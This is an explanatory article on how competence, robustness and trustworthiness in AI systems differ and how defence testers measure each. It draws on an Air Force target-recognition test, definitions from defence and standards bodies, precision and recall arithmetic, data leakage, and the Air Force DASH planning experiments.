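# Competence, robustness and trustworthiness in AI systems: how they differ and how each is tested

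## What the three properties are and why testers separate them

Engineers and buyers look for competence, robustness and trustworthiness in an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they let anyone depend on it. Competence is how well the system performs its intended task under the conditions its developers built and tested it for. Robustness is how well that performance holds up when conditions change or somebody interferes. Trustworthiness is how much the system deserves to be relied on. A system can't be trustworthy without competence and robustness, but it can have both and still be unfit to rely on.

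A US Air Force test from around 2021 shows that a system can be competent under some conditions without being robust or trustworthy. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental program for recognising targets in sensor data. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at first, when its sensor was searching for one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Then it got data from another sensor, which was searching for several missiles from almost directly overhead. "It actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time," Simpson said. He was more worried that the program estimated its own accuracy at about 90 percent. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

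This is an official's spoken account of one test, not a published study. Defense One does not give the number of images, a description of the model or the actual score for the first sensor. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from the result which change lowered performance. The article calls this "a subtle tweak", which seems to understate it. Air Force Magazine (2021) listed the story in its news digest of 13 December 2021, and journalists have retold it since, not always carefully. In 2026 Air Force Times reported that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but the original report describes only a test with a second sensor.

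Still, the case illustrates all three properties. By Simpson's account, the program could do the task on one missile seen at an angle, so it was competent there. It failed when conditions changed, so it lacked robustness, at least against that change. It was also not trustworthy, because an analyst who took the 90 percent at face value would have accepted a run of answers that were mostly wrong.

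That last question is about trustworthiness, which covers more than accuracy. A trustworthy system dependably does its task, avoids doing what it should not, and has operators who use it correctly. Even if the Air Force had retrained the program on overhead images and restored its accuracy, someone would still have to find out how it fails, such as by missing a launcher or mistaking a school bus for one, and whether its operators know when to overrule it.

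### Learning from examples

To understand Simpson's complaint about training data, readers need to know roughly how such programs are made. In ordinary software, a programmer writes out the procedure. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that in machine learning, developers instead let a model learn a procedure from many examples, with corrective feedback when it gets an example wrong.

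The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A model that works on images may have hundreds of millions of them. For a target recogniser, the developers would typically supply images labelled with the right answers. The model learns from these examples, and nobody writes down what a missile looks like. A learning algorithm compares the model's outputs with the labels, scores them with a formula called the objective function, and adjusts the parameters to improve the score. It repeats this until the score stops improving.

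So the examples take the place of a written specification. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, says that training data "partially expresses requirements". If every picture of a missile shows it from the side, the developers have in effect asked for a system that recognises missiles seen from the side.

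Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, blames this kind of lopsided data for what engineers call "brittle AI", an algorithm that cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Too many images come from one vantage point and too few from other angles, distances or conditions. Driverless-car researchers can collect more images, but Defense One points out that it is much harder to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side.

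To check a model, developers set aside part of their data, typically 10 to 30 percent, as test data that the model never sees while it is learning. They also use a rotating portion of the remainder, called validation data, to monitor and tune the learning. Dstl compares testing a model on its training data to handing a student the exam paper along with the answers. The test data must still be related to the training data, or the test will cover a subject the model was never taught.

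Test data drawn from the same pool as the training data has the same gaps. A recogniser trained on oblique views and tested on other oblique views could earn a high score, which would be a valid measure of its competence.

To learn about anything else, testers need data from another source. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, requires them to keep an independent test set that shares no items with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The set must resemble real operations and mix familiar kinds of example ("in-distribution" samples) with new kinds ("out-of-distribution" samples). Simpson's second sensor amounted to an out-of-distribution test. The manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples and explicitly excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, until testing procedures for it mature.

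### Where a system is meant to work

A system's operational domain is the range of conditions in which it is meant to work and for which there is evidence that it does. Dstl gives the example of an autonomous vehicle designed for American interstates, which nobody should expect to perform well on British country lanes. Dstl also counts pictures from a faulty camera and inputs that an attacker might supply as part of the operational domain.

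On the evidence Simpson described, the recogniser's operational domain was one sensor's oblique view of one missile. The Air Force presumably wanted a wider domain, but it had no evidence about one until the second test, in which the recogniser performed poorly.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use, and it is close to unavoidable. It can be caused by a new sensor, a new region, an enemy who changes tactics, or the passage of time (testers often call the gradual kind "drift"). The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of an expert committee's report on testing Air Force AI, sets two standards for training data. The data should be sound, meaning that each item is a legitimate example of what the system might receive, and complete, meaning that the items cover everything it might receive. Soundness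 is easier to achieve than completeness, which is out of reach in practice because real conditions keep changing, rare events are hard to photograph, and nobody can collect data on a situation that has not happened yet. The recogniser's images may well have been sound, but they were plainly incomplete.

### The model and the system around it

So far "the recogniser" has meant a model, which is a component that turns inputs into outputs, and Simpson's 25 percent is a figure for a model. A military unit receives a system, which includes the model, its sensors, its computing hardware, the rest of the software and a screen with a person in front of it.

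The distinction matters because a system can fail even when its model is good. The hardware in the field often represents numbers less precisely than the hardware the developers trained on, which can change the model's answers. A correct answer can also come too late. In an example from Dstl, a vehicle correctly decides to turn, but only three seconds after it has hit a tree.

Engineers can also build a tolerable system around a brittle model. One method is runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks each input while the system is running. If an input is unlike anything in the model's training data, the system switches to a simpler, more dependable program or to a human. A good enough monitor might have caught the overhead images in the Air Force test, which would have made the system more robust without making the model any better at recognising missiles. As the Department of Defense guidebook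 makes clear, this method requires more testing, because somebody has to show that the monitor detects problems reliably, that the switch happens in time, and that the fallback can do the job.

### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces separated questions like these long before machine learning. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the components, and then the assembled system, meet the specification in the contract. In operational testing, representative users operate the system in conditions as close as possible to combat to determine whether it accomplishes its mission.

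The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) recounts that aircraft went through developmental testing and then operational testing, in strict order ("DAF" is the Department of the Air Force). An aircraft that failed developmental testing went back to its designers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. Aircraft that passed both went to the squadrons, whose crews had learned over some 70 years to trust the testers' judgment.

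A system can pass developmental testing and fail operational testing. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. The contract rewards a high probability of detecting an attack, so training penalizes every missed attack heavily, and the model learns to sound the alarm on very little evidence. The detector meets its specification but may raise so many false alarms that no unit can use it. The think tank CNAS (2025) says more generally that technical measures of a system's performance may not reflect how well it performs in operations.

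Developmental and operational testing each cover more than one property. Developmental testing yields most of the evidence about competence and can also probe robustness. Operational testing adds realistic conditions, enemy interference and, above all, users. The Department of Defense manual requires operational testers to examine how well users can predict what the system will do and whether they notice when it misbehaves.

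Some faults only show up when an expert checks the output. An official quoted in Breaking Defense (2025) said that AI planning aids in Air Force trials produced battle plans quickly but with subtle errors, such as not allowing for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. A test that counted only plans per hour would have scored those tools highly.

Machine learning also disrupts the order of the stages. When conditions change, developers usually retrain the model on new data, and testers then have to evaluate the new version. The National Academies committee found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI, and concluded that the old process, which had worked well for most Air Force weapons, fails for AI. It wanted an operational test, if necessary a short one in simulation, before each substantive update was fielded to systems that perform critical missions,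 especially those that can have lethal effects. The Pentagon's operational test office had no formal AI guidance when the committee reported in 2023. The manual came out in December 2024 and requires testing to keep pace with the model's development and continue after the system enters service.

### Why one score cannot answer all three questions

The single score people often use to summarise all this depends on the testers' choice of images as well as on the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the Air Force recogniser was right 95 percent of the time on the oblique views, compared with its 25 percent on the overhead ones. On a test set with nine oblique images for every overhead image, its overall score would be 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 25 = 88 percent. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the same model would score 60 percent. A commander can infer very little from either score about how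 the model will do on next week's images, unless they come in the same proportions as the test set.

Real figures show the same spread. Maven, a Pentagon targeting platform that combines satellite, drone and radar data, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall, against 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 percent. Someone who saw only the overall rate would not have known about this drop. These are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, so they may not describe the current version.

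Breaking the score down by condition helps, but only for the conditions somebody thought to test. With most machines, engineers can test at chosen points and estimate behaviour between them, because it changes smoothly except in places they usually know in advance. Aircraft, for example, handle oddly near the speed of sound, which engineers can calculate. For most machine-learning models, the Department of Defense guidebook says, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes will occur, and a tiny change in the input can flip the output. It therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, probably with different methods. A planned grid of trials may be enough to measure the average, but to find the worst case, testers have to search, using each result to decide where to test next.

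A score also counts every error the same. Suppose two recognisers are both right 88 percent of the time. One makes its errors on faint, distant objects and gives those answers low confidence, so an analyst knows which ones to check. The other gives every answer high confidence and goes wrong whenever the enemy parks a decoy nearby. An officer should treat the two differently, but can't tell them apart by their scores alone.

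A test score usually describes only the model, but the decision to rely on an AI concerns the model, its system and its users together. The National Academies committee proposes a more useful measure, which is whether a person working with the AI does better than the person alone, the AI alone, or the previous version of the pair. Testers can only find that out by including people in the test.

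## How defence and standards bodies define the three properties

Defence ministries and standards bodies broadly agree that AI systems should be trustworthy, but not on what "trustworthy" covers. They also use "robustness" in several senses and seldom apply "competence" to machines. A buyer who sees "robust" in both a British directive and an American manual can't assume that both require the same test.

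### Tate's three conditions

The clearest definition of trustworthiness is one analyst's proposal. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well.
2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing anything undesirable.
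3. When it works with its intended users, they dependably use it correctly.

David Tate wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. A Pentagon office sponsored the paper, but the definition is Tate's and not Department of Defense policy.

The phrase "to the extent that" makes trustworthiness a matter of degree. "Dependably" appears in every condition, so one good performance is not enough. The first two conditions apply only to correct use, which is fair to designers because nobody should blame a system for failing at a job it was not meant to do. On their own, those two conditions would let a designer blame every failure on misuse, which the third condition prevents.

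In Tate's example, a self-driving car cannot be trustworthy because it may suddenly need its driver to take decisive action after hours of boredom, and people are very bad at monitoring a task they have no other part in. This is true even if the car drives well and its instructions tell the driver to keep watching the road. Tate also cites AI systems that help doctors look for cancer in medical images. Doctors found more cancers with these systems in controlled experiments, but in everyday clinical use the systems raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

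Trust, unlike trustworthiness, is a person's attitude, and it can change even when the machine stays the same. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that this may have reassured passengers but was irrelevant to regulators.

Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in specified contexts. A system can therefore be trustworthy before anyone has assured it. Tate compares this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support.

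Other bodies use the same words a little differently. Dstl defines assurance as something that provides "a compelling case" for trustworthiness, so it uses the word for an argument, while Tate uses it for the confidence that an argument produces. JFAC, a US military centre for software and hardware assurance, defines trustworthiness as "the measure of deserving/receiving trust", but deserving trust is very different from receiving it. For example, an analyst might have placed plenty of trust in the Air Force recogniser that reported its own accuracy as 90 percent, even though it deserved very little.

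In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) offer testers working definitions of trust and trustworthiness. They see trustworthiness as centred on technology and want to look beyond it to how people develop trust. Their criticism seems fair when applied to checklists of technical properties, but less fair when applied to Tate's definition, which already includes a condition about users.

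### American, British and European terms

The glossary in the Department of Defense manual on operational testing has no entry for competence, robustness or trustworthiness. The nearest entry to competence is "accuracy", the percentage of correct predictions a model makes on a specific dataset. The entry for "reliable" is much broader and covers much of both competence and robustness. It describes AI that has well-defined uses, is tested within those uses throughout its life, gives consistent and accurate outputs, withstands errors and recovers quickly from interruptions.

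In the body of the manual, robustness is one of several measures of a model's performance, alongside accuracy, precision (the share of the model's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real targets that it finds). For a complete system, testers judge operational effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, where it applies, lethality. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) calls this kind of testing "a mission capability assessment". So an American official who wants to know whether a system is competent may ask about the model's accuracy, or about the whole system's effectiveness or capability.

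The UK Ministry of Defence prefers the term "dependable". Its 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) relates dependability to how much a user can rely on a system's "safe, secure and correct operation" in a given context, which includes the mission, the people involved, the environment and the system's own constraints. Dependability in this sense is very close to trustworthiness. The ministry declines to provide a scale for it, but requires that confidence in a system be proportionate to how much people rely on that system.

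In the same directive, "competence" describes people. Staff need appropriate competence to work with AI, and suppliers must demonstrate competence to deliver it. Robustness comes under reliability, one of the ministry's five ethical principles for AI. This principle requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", so reliability is both its name and one of its requirements. *The UK's AI Principles*, a web page on military ethics, explains the principle as consistent and predictable operation "under varied and potentially extreme conditions", which is roughly what other bodies mean by robustness.

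The UK Ministry of Defence took these principles from its earlier policy, *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022). "Trustworthiness" there seems to describe the ministry as much as its AI systems, since officials promise to give assurance to colleagues, industry and society, "thereby demonstrating trustworthiness".

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by a volunteer group from industry, universities and defence ministries, has the longest list, dividing trustworthiness into 45 properties. These include accuracy, robustness and reliability, but also sovereignty, which concerns whether states keep proper control of their technology, and certification, which is a process and not really a property of a system. The group suggests that developers start from the risks of a particular system, link each risk to the relevant properties, and use the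 metrics for those properties to check whether their safeguards work.

An annex from the European Defence Agency defines 45 properties and suggests metrics for all but 14 of them. Predictability is one of the 14. The entry closest to competence is "model correctness", a model's ability to maintain its performance under all nominal conditions in its operational design domain (the range of conditions its designers specify). This definition comes from a draft aviation standard, and the suggested metric is accuracy.

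### Civilian standards

For robustness, the European Defence Agency cites ISO/IEC 22989:2022, the international standard for AI vocabulary. The agency words the definition as the ability to maintain the intended level of performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet that definition if it were taken literally. For example, a recogniser that depends on an ordinary camera won't maintain its performance in total darkness. Nor could any finite set of tests cover every circumstance.

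ISO/IEC 22989 also defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25059:2023, sets out a quality model for AI systems that makes robustness part of reliability.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, far fewer than the Europeans do. The first, "valid and reliable", includes accuracy and robustness. NIST treats it as the base for the other six, which cover safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability; privacy; and fairness.

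The EU's AI Act sets accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk AI systems, but the European Defence Agency notes that the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Robustness and knowing when to stop

Engineers who work on cars, medical robots and power grids offer a more practical definition of robustness. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes it as the ability to create learned components that perform accurately despite "a known range of perturbations or disturbances in the input". Because this definition requires a stated range, testers can sample it and report how the component performed.

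The committee separates this from what it calls competence modelling, the ability to detect when an input lies outside a component's "domain of competence". In its example, a medical system that reads X-rays should detect that something is unfamiliar when an image shows a new disease it has not been trained to recognise.

Suppose developers have shown that a target recogniser works in haze when visibility is above two kilometres. Robustness means that it keeps identifying targets correctly as the haze thickens towards that limit. Competence modelling means that it detects when visibility drops to 500 metres, or when a vehicle is of a type that was not in its training data, and alerts someone else to take over. A system can have either ability without the other. The Air Force recogniser apparently had neither, at least for the second sensor, since its accuracy fell sharply while its confidence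 stayed high.

Competence modelling is different from competence, because a recogniser can be excellent at its task without any model of where its skill ends. Competence modelling is better seen as a way to help make a system trustworthy, since it gives operators a chance to stop relying on the system at the right moment.

The committee leaves trustworthiness out of its report, grouping it with privacy, fairness and other concerns beyond physical harm. It says these deserve serious attention elsewhere.

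### Where the words clash

| Source | Nearest term to competence | Where robustness belongs | Treatment of trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tate | Doing the intended task well | Implied by "dependably" | Three conditions |
| Department of Defense manual | Accuracy; effectiveness | Among measures of model performance | Not defined |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Correct operation | Under reliability | Closest term is dependability |
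| European Defence Agency annex | Model correctness | Listed beside reliability | 45 properties |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Validity; accuracy | Under "valid and reliable" | Seven characteristics |
| National Academies, 2025 | Accuracy within a domain of competence | A separate research goal | Outside the study's scope |

None of these documents defines competence, robustness and trustworthiness as a set. ISO/IEC 22989 comes fairly close because it defines robustness, reliability and trustworthiness, but it has no matching term for competence.

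Some of the differences are only in labels. Whether a contract says "accuracy" or "model correctness" matters little if both parties know which test they mean. Other differences could mislead a buyer. The British directive includes safety and security in "dependability", while the European Defence Agency defines it as the "ability to perform as and when required" and suggests measuring it by failure rates and numbers of faults. A targeting aid that never breaks down but lets anyone access its data could be dependable under the European definition but not the British one.

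The meanings of "reliability" and "consistency" also vary. Engineers usually call a machine reliable if it performs as intended, repeatedly, over a stated period and under stated conditions. The European annex follows that usage in listing reliability and robustness as separate properties, but it also includes resistance to adversarial inputs among its tests of reliability. Adding the scores for the two properties would therefore count some of the same evidence twice. The annex uses "consistency" to mean that data are free from contradictions, and "repeatability" to mean getting the same result from repeated measurements.

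Buyers are safest if they ignore the label and ask which task the tester set, under what conditions and with what interference, and who operated the system.

### Does trustworthiness contain the other two?

Even once the terms are settled, it is unclear how the three properties relate. Trustworthiness could be separate from competence and robustness and concern good conduct, meaning avoiding harm, keeping secrets and staying under control. It could also be a wider property that includes the other two.

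Treating trustworthiness as a separate property lets each of the three have its own tests and specialists. It also avoids double counting. If trustworthiness already includes competence, a buyer who scores a system on all three will count its competence twice.

But a system can have this narrow kind of trustworthiness without being able to do its job. A target recogniser that never reports a target would qualify, because it would never mistake a school bus for a missile launcher, has no secrets to leak and could hardly be misused by its operators. Yet nobody should rely on it to find targets. If being trustworthy means deserving reliance, a trustworthy system must also be competent. Tate's first condition requires this, and NIST's framework makes "valid and reliable" the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness.

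The properties are also hard to separate in practice. Tate observes that engineers building toasters or telephones could leave safety, security and performance to different specialists, because mostly different things affected each one. In a self-driving car, they are tightly linked. A security flaw that lets an attacker blind the car's camera is also a safety hazard, and the car will drive badly if the attacker uses it.

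A list of properties like the European one doesn't settle how they combine, so the term "trustworthiness" is still useful even if it covers all of them. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a recogniser's excellent accuracy does not make up for revealing where friendly troops are. It makes more sense to treat Tate's conditions as minimum standards, all of which a system has to meet well enough for the job. The third condition concerns the system and its users together, so a score for the model alone cannot show that it is met.

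In Tate's terms, trustworthiness is a fact about the system, and assurance is a decision about it. Similarly, whether a bridge will hold a 20-tonne lorry is a fact about the bridge, even if nobody has worked it out, but deciding whether to let such lorries across depends on the evidence and on how bad a collapse would be. The ISO/IEC 22989 definition combines the two by requiring that somebody can verify that the system meets expectations. By that definition, a system that would serve its users perfectly isn't trustworthy if nobody knows how to check it.

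Tate's usage seems better for thinking about tests because it allows for a test to be wrong. An authority can approve a system that doesn't deserve to be relied on, or reject one that does. So trustworthiness is best understood as a property that a system has whether or not anyone has judged it properly, and that includes competence, robustness, good conduct and correct use.

### Trying the definition on two systems

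Tate's conditions match the other terms fairly well. Doing the intended job well is competence. "Dependably" covers robustness, reliability and consistency. Trustworthiness adds the rest of the second and third conditions.

How much robustness a system needs depends on what counts as correct use. If the Air Force had restricted its recogniser to oblique views of one missile, the recogniser could have met the first condition without coping with overhead images. A supplier could exploit this by defining correct use so narrowly that almost any system would meet the first two conditions. The third would then be harder to meet, because somebody would have to show that tired operators in the middle of a battle will keep the system within its limits.

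A recogniser might be right 95 percent of the time across its whole operational domain but be insecure because its developers neglected security. The UK Ministry of Defence requires security analyses to consider both data breaches and misleading inputs that cause a wrong output. These two problems affect the verdict on the recogniser differently.

If an enemy can paint a pattern on a launcher that makes the recogniser miss it, the recogniser lacks robustness and fails Tate's first condition. It fails the second condition if an enemy can get it to reveal the classified images it learned from. It may still identify launchers correctly throughout such an attack, and in that sense be robust. Testers who measured only its accuracy, even during the attack, would therefore pass it.

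Tate's wording also doesn't quite cover an attack in which an intruder takes over the recogniser and uses it to look for friendly vehicles. The first two conditions apply only to correct use and the third only to intended users, so none of them applies to the intruder. Read literally, the definition doesn't rule out a system that anybody can hijack. Tate obviously doesn't intend this, since he treats cybersecurity as a dimension of trustworthiness. The simplest repair is to count obeying an intruder as an undesirable thing, whether or not anyone is using the system correctly at the time.

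The opposite case is a recogniser with modest skill that is dependable within narrow limits. Suppose it finds only 60 percent of launchers and works only in daylight and clear weather, but in those conditions its performance hardly varies and it almost never raises a false alarm. It rejects images from any other conditions, and its operators know all this.

With the same test scores, the recogniser can be trustworthy for one job and not for another. Suppose an analyst searches first and finds 80 launchers out of 100. If the recogniser does as well as usual on the 20 that the analyst missed, it will find another 12 with very few false alarms, so it deserves to be relied on for that job. But if a commander uses it as the only search before sending troops forward, it will miss 40 launchers out of 100, which is too many for it to be trustworthy.

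The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that some systems can tolerate a certain number of wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. The National Academies committee expects safety engineers to build dependable systems out of fallible parts. According to the committee, the best image-recognition algorithm is 97.0 percent accurate on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, so it gets 3 in every 100 images wrong. A common requirement for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion, about 30 million times lower. The committee doesn't think existing machine-learning methods can close that gap alone, so engineers have to add safeguards, such as fault detection, or radar that still works when the camera's object recognition fails. A trustworthy system therefore has to be competent as a whole, and it may be much more competent than the model inside it.

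## Competence: what a good test score shows

A claim that a system is competent has to specify a task, a set of conditions and a standard of success. "The recogniser is 90 percent accurate" omits all three. A tester can check a fuller claim, such as "In daylight images from this sensor, the recogniser finds at least 90 percent of missile launchers and raises a false alarm on no more than 1 in 100 other vehicles." The standard can be a fixed number, as here, or a comparison with the people who do the job now.

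### Counting hits and false alarms

When a model answers yes or no, each test item has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a launcher that the model flags, and a false negative is a launcher that it misses. A false positive, or false alarm, is any other vehicle that it flags, and a true negative is any other vehicle that it does not flag. Testers record the number of each in a grid called a confusion matrix.

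Suppose a detector examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It flags 95 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 true positives (TP) | 49 false positives (FP) | 68 |
| No alert | 1 false negative (FN) | 931 true negatives (TN) | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The usual measures come straight from these counts:

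- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all items = 950 / 1,000 = 95 percent
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 19 / 20 = 95 percent
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 49 / 980 = 5 percent
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 19 / 68 = 28 percent

The first three numbers look good, but 72 percent of the alerts are wrong. This happens because launchers are rare, so a small share of the other vehicles outnumbers nearly all of the launchers. Statisticians call the launchers' share of all the vehicles the base rate. With base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f:

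precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The same detector would have a precision of 95 percent if half the vehicles were launchers, but below 2 percent if only one in 1,000 were.

Accuracy is an especially poor measure here. A program that never raised an alert would be right about 980 of the 1,000 vehicles, three percentage points better than the detector, but would find no launchers. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a useless terrorism predictor that is 99.99999 percent accurate because it always predicts no attack.

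Whether 28 percent precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. If an analyst spends a minute on each one, checking all 68 takes little more than an hour and finds 19 launchers, which is much better than searching through 1,000 vehicles. If each alert triggers a missile strike, the same precision is unacceptable, because 49 of the 68 strikes would be aimed at vehicles that aren't launchers.

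Developers can usually trade one kind of error for the other. Most detectors give each item a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a higher threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent and recall to 80 percent. The detector would then find 16 launchers and raise about five false alarms, for a precision of about 77 percent, but it would miss four launchers instead of one. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so users can compare the options, but they still have to choose a threshold themselves.

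Some testers combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The original detector gets 0.43. A detector with the two figures reversed would get the same score, although it would be right in 95 percent of its alerts and find only 28 percent of the launchers. The guidebook points out that for most real missions, decision makers care which of the two detectors they get.

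Testers need different measures for models that estimate quantities. Suppose two models each estimate the distance to four targets. One is wrong by 10 metres every time, and the other is exactly right three times and wrong by 40 metres once. Both have an average error of 10 metres. If testers square the errors before averaging them, the second model scores four times worse (400 against 100). Squaring suits a job in which one large error does more harm than several small ones.

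### Four kinds of data

All these measures depend on the test items. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Developers |
| Validation | Developers monitor learning and tune settings | Developers |
| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model | Both |
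| Independent test | Testers assess the model for operational use | Testers only |

The validation data come from the same population as the training data, and the test data may too. Developers and testers share the test set so that they evaluate the model in the same way. The independent set has to include some spurious or erroneous inputs, because a sensor in the field will produce them.

Leakage occurs when information about the test items reaches the model or its developers before the test. The simplest case is an image that appears in both the training and test sets, but near-duplicates are almost as harmful. If a drone films one launcher for a minute and the developers split the frames at random between the two sets, the model will be tested on frames that look almost identical to those it trained on. A high score may then mean only that the model has memorized that launcher. The manual's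 ban on sharing items between the independent set and the developers' data doesn't strictly prevent this, because successive frames are different items. It is safer to put everything from one flight, or one location, into the same dataset.

Leakage can also happen without anyone copying data. Suppose developers build 20 versions of a model, each with a long-run accuracy of 80 percent, and test them all on the same 400 images. Chance alone will typically move each score a couple of percentage points up or down. If the versions make their errors independently, the best will typically score about 84 percent. Developers who pick that version and report its score overstate its accuracy by about four points. This is a good reason to keep the independent set away from developers. Testers who report results on it after every new version also gradually leak information about it, so it helps that the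 manual expects the set to grow over time.

Another problem with testing general-purpose models is that their training data may include the test questions. These models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, where people publish benchmark questions and discuss the answers. Outside testers often can't find out which questions were in the training data.

Even a test set free of leaks can differ from the mission. Testers often include extra launchers, because 20 are too few to measure recall well. This is sensible, but it inflates the measured precision. The example detector's precision is 95 percent on a test set that is half launchers, but 28 percent in the field. Testers can avoid this error by measuring recall and the false-alarm rate, then calculating precision for the base rate they expect on the mission.

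Wrong proportions in the training data also cause errors. The Department of Defense guidebook mentions models that report giraffes in pictures that contain none, because the training data contained too many giraffes. It advises testers to check whether the labels include every category that matters to the mission, and whether things appear as often, and in the same combinations, as they do in reality. A recogniser trained only on pictures of launchers standing alone may fail to recognise one parked among fuel trucks.

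### From model scores to usable plans

A commander wants to know whether the AI makes the mission go better, and a model's test score is only indirect evidence of that. The US Air Force has tried to get better evidence through a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams build planning tools in about two weeks and the Air Force compares the tools with military staff.

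The second round, DASH-2, took place in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. The task was to plan how to strike a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff working as usual produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced 10 in roughly eight seconds, making the tools about 400 times as fast per plan. But these were the planning aids with the subtle errors over sensors and weather, so not all their plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, one of the programme's leaders, gives the example of choosing an infrared weapon despite cloud.

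*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the official account from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), is more favorable. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and reports that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Both accounts could be right, since human planners make mistakes too, but the official one gives no error rate for human planners.

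Even if 30 percent of the AI plans were bad, the tools would still produce about 280 good plans for every one from the staff, but someone would have to work out which ones were good. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If an officer needed one minute to check each solution, a single problem would take five hours. A better measure would be the time until a commander has a plan that someone competent has checked, but none of these accounts includes it.

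DASH-3, in September 2025, did produce figures for the quality of plans. Teams had to plan more complicated operations, such as moving aircraft to new bases. Henley reports in the Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The human planners took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. The tools were "up to 90% faster", which presumably means they took as little as a tenth of the time. That is a much smaller speed advantage than in DASH-2, though the task was harder.

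The test conditions may help explain the human score. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately took the participants outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved other kinds of forces. They worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data they normally use. The AI tools were also new to the material, but the company behind the best one had reorganised all the data and translated the written briefing into a form its software could use.

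The 97 percent score also belongs to the best of several tools, and neither account gives scores for the others. The score doesn't show that the developers fixed the mistake with cloud, because the simulation could not fully include weather and staff introduced effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. Col. John Ohlund, who runs the programme, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting these plans is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. DASH-3 is decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can outplan rushed people working on unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence about how it would compare with experienced staff using their own data.

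Later rounds have added little evidence about quality. In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for the functions tested in the first three rounds. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain as saying that the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now do five or six in that time. Neither that article nor Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers a further DASH round, gives a viability rate.

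### Scoring agents and general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended task. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions using software tools. It may reach the same goal in many different ways, so testers can't simply compare each action with a label. They usually set tasks with an outcome they can check, such as a program that has to run correctly, and measure the share of attempts that succeed.

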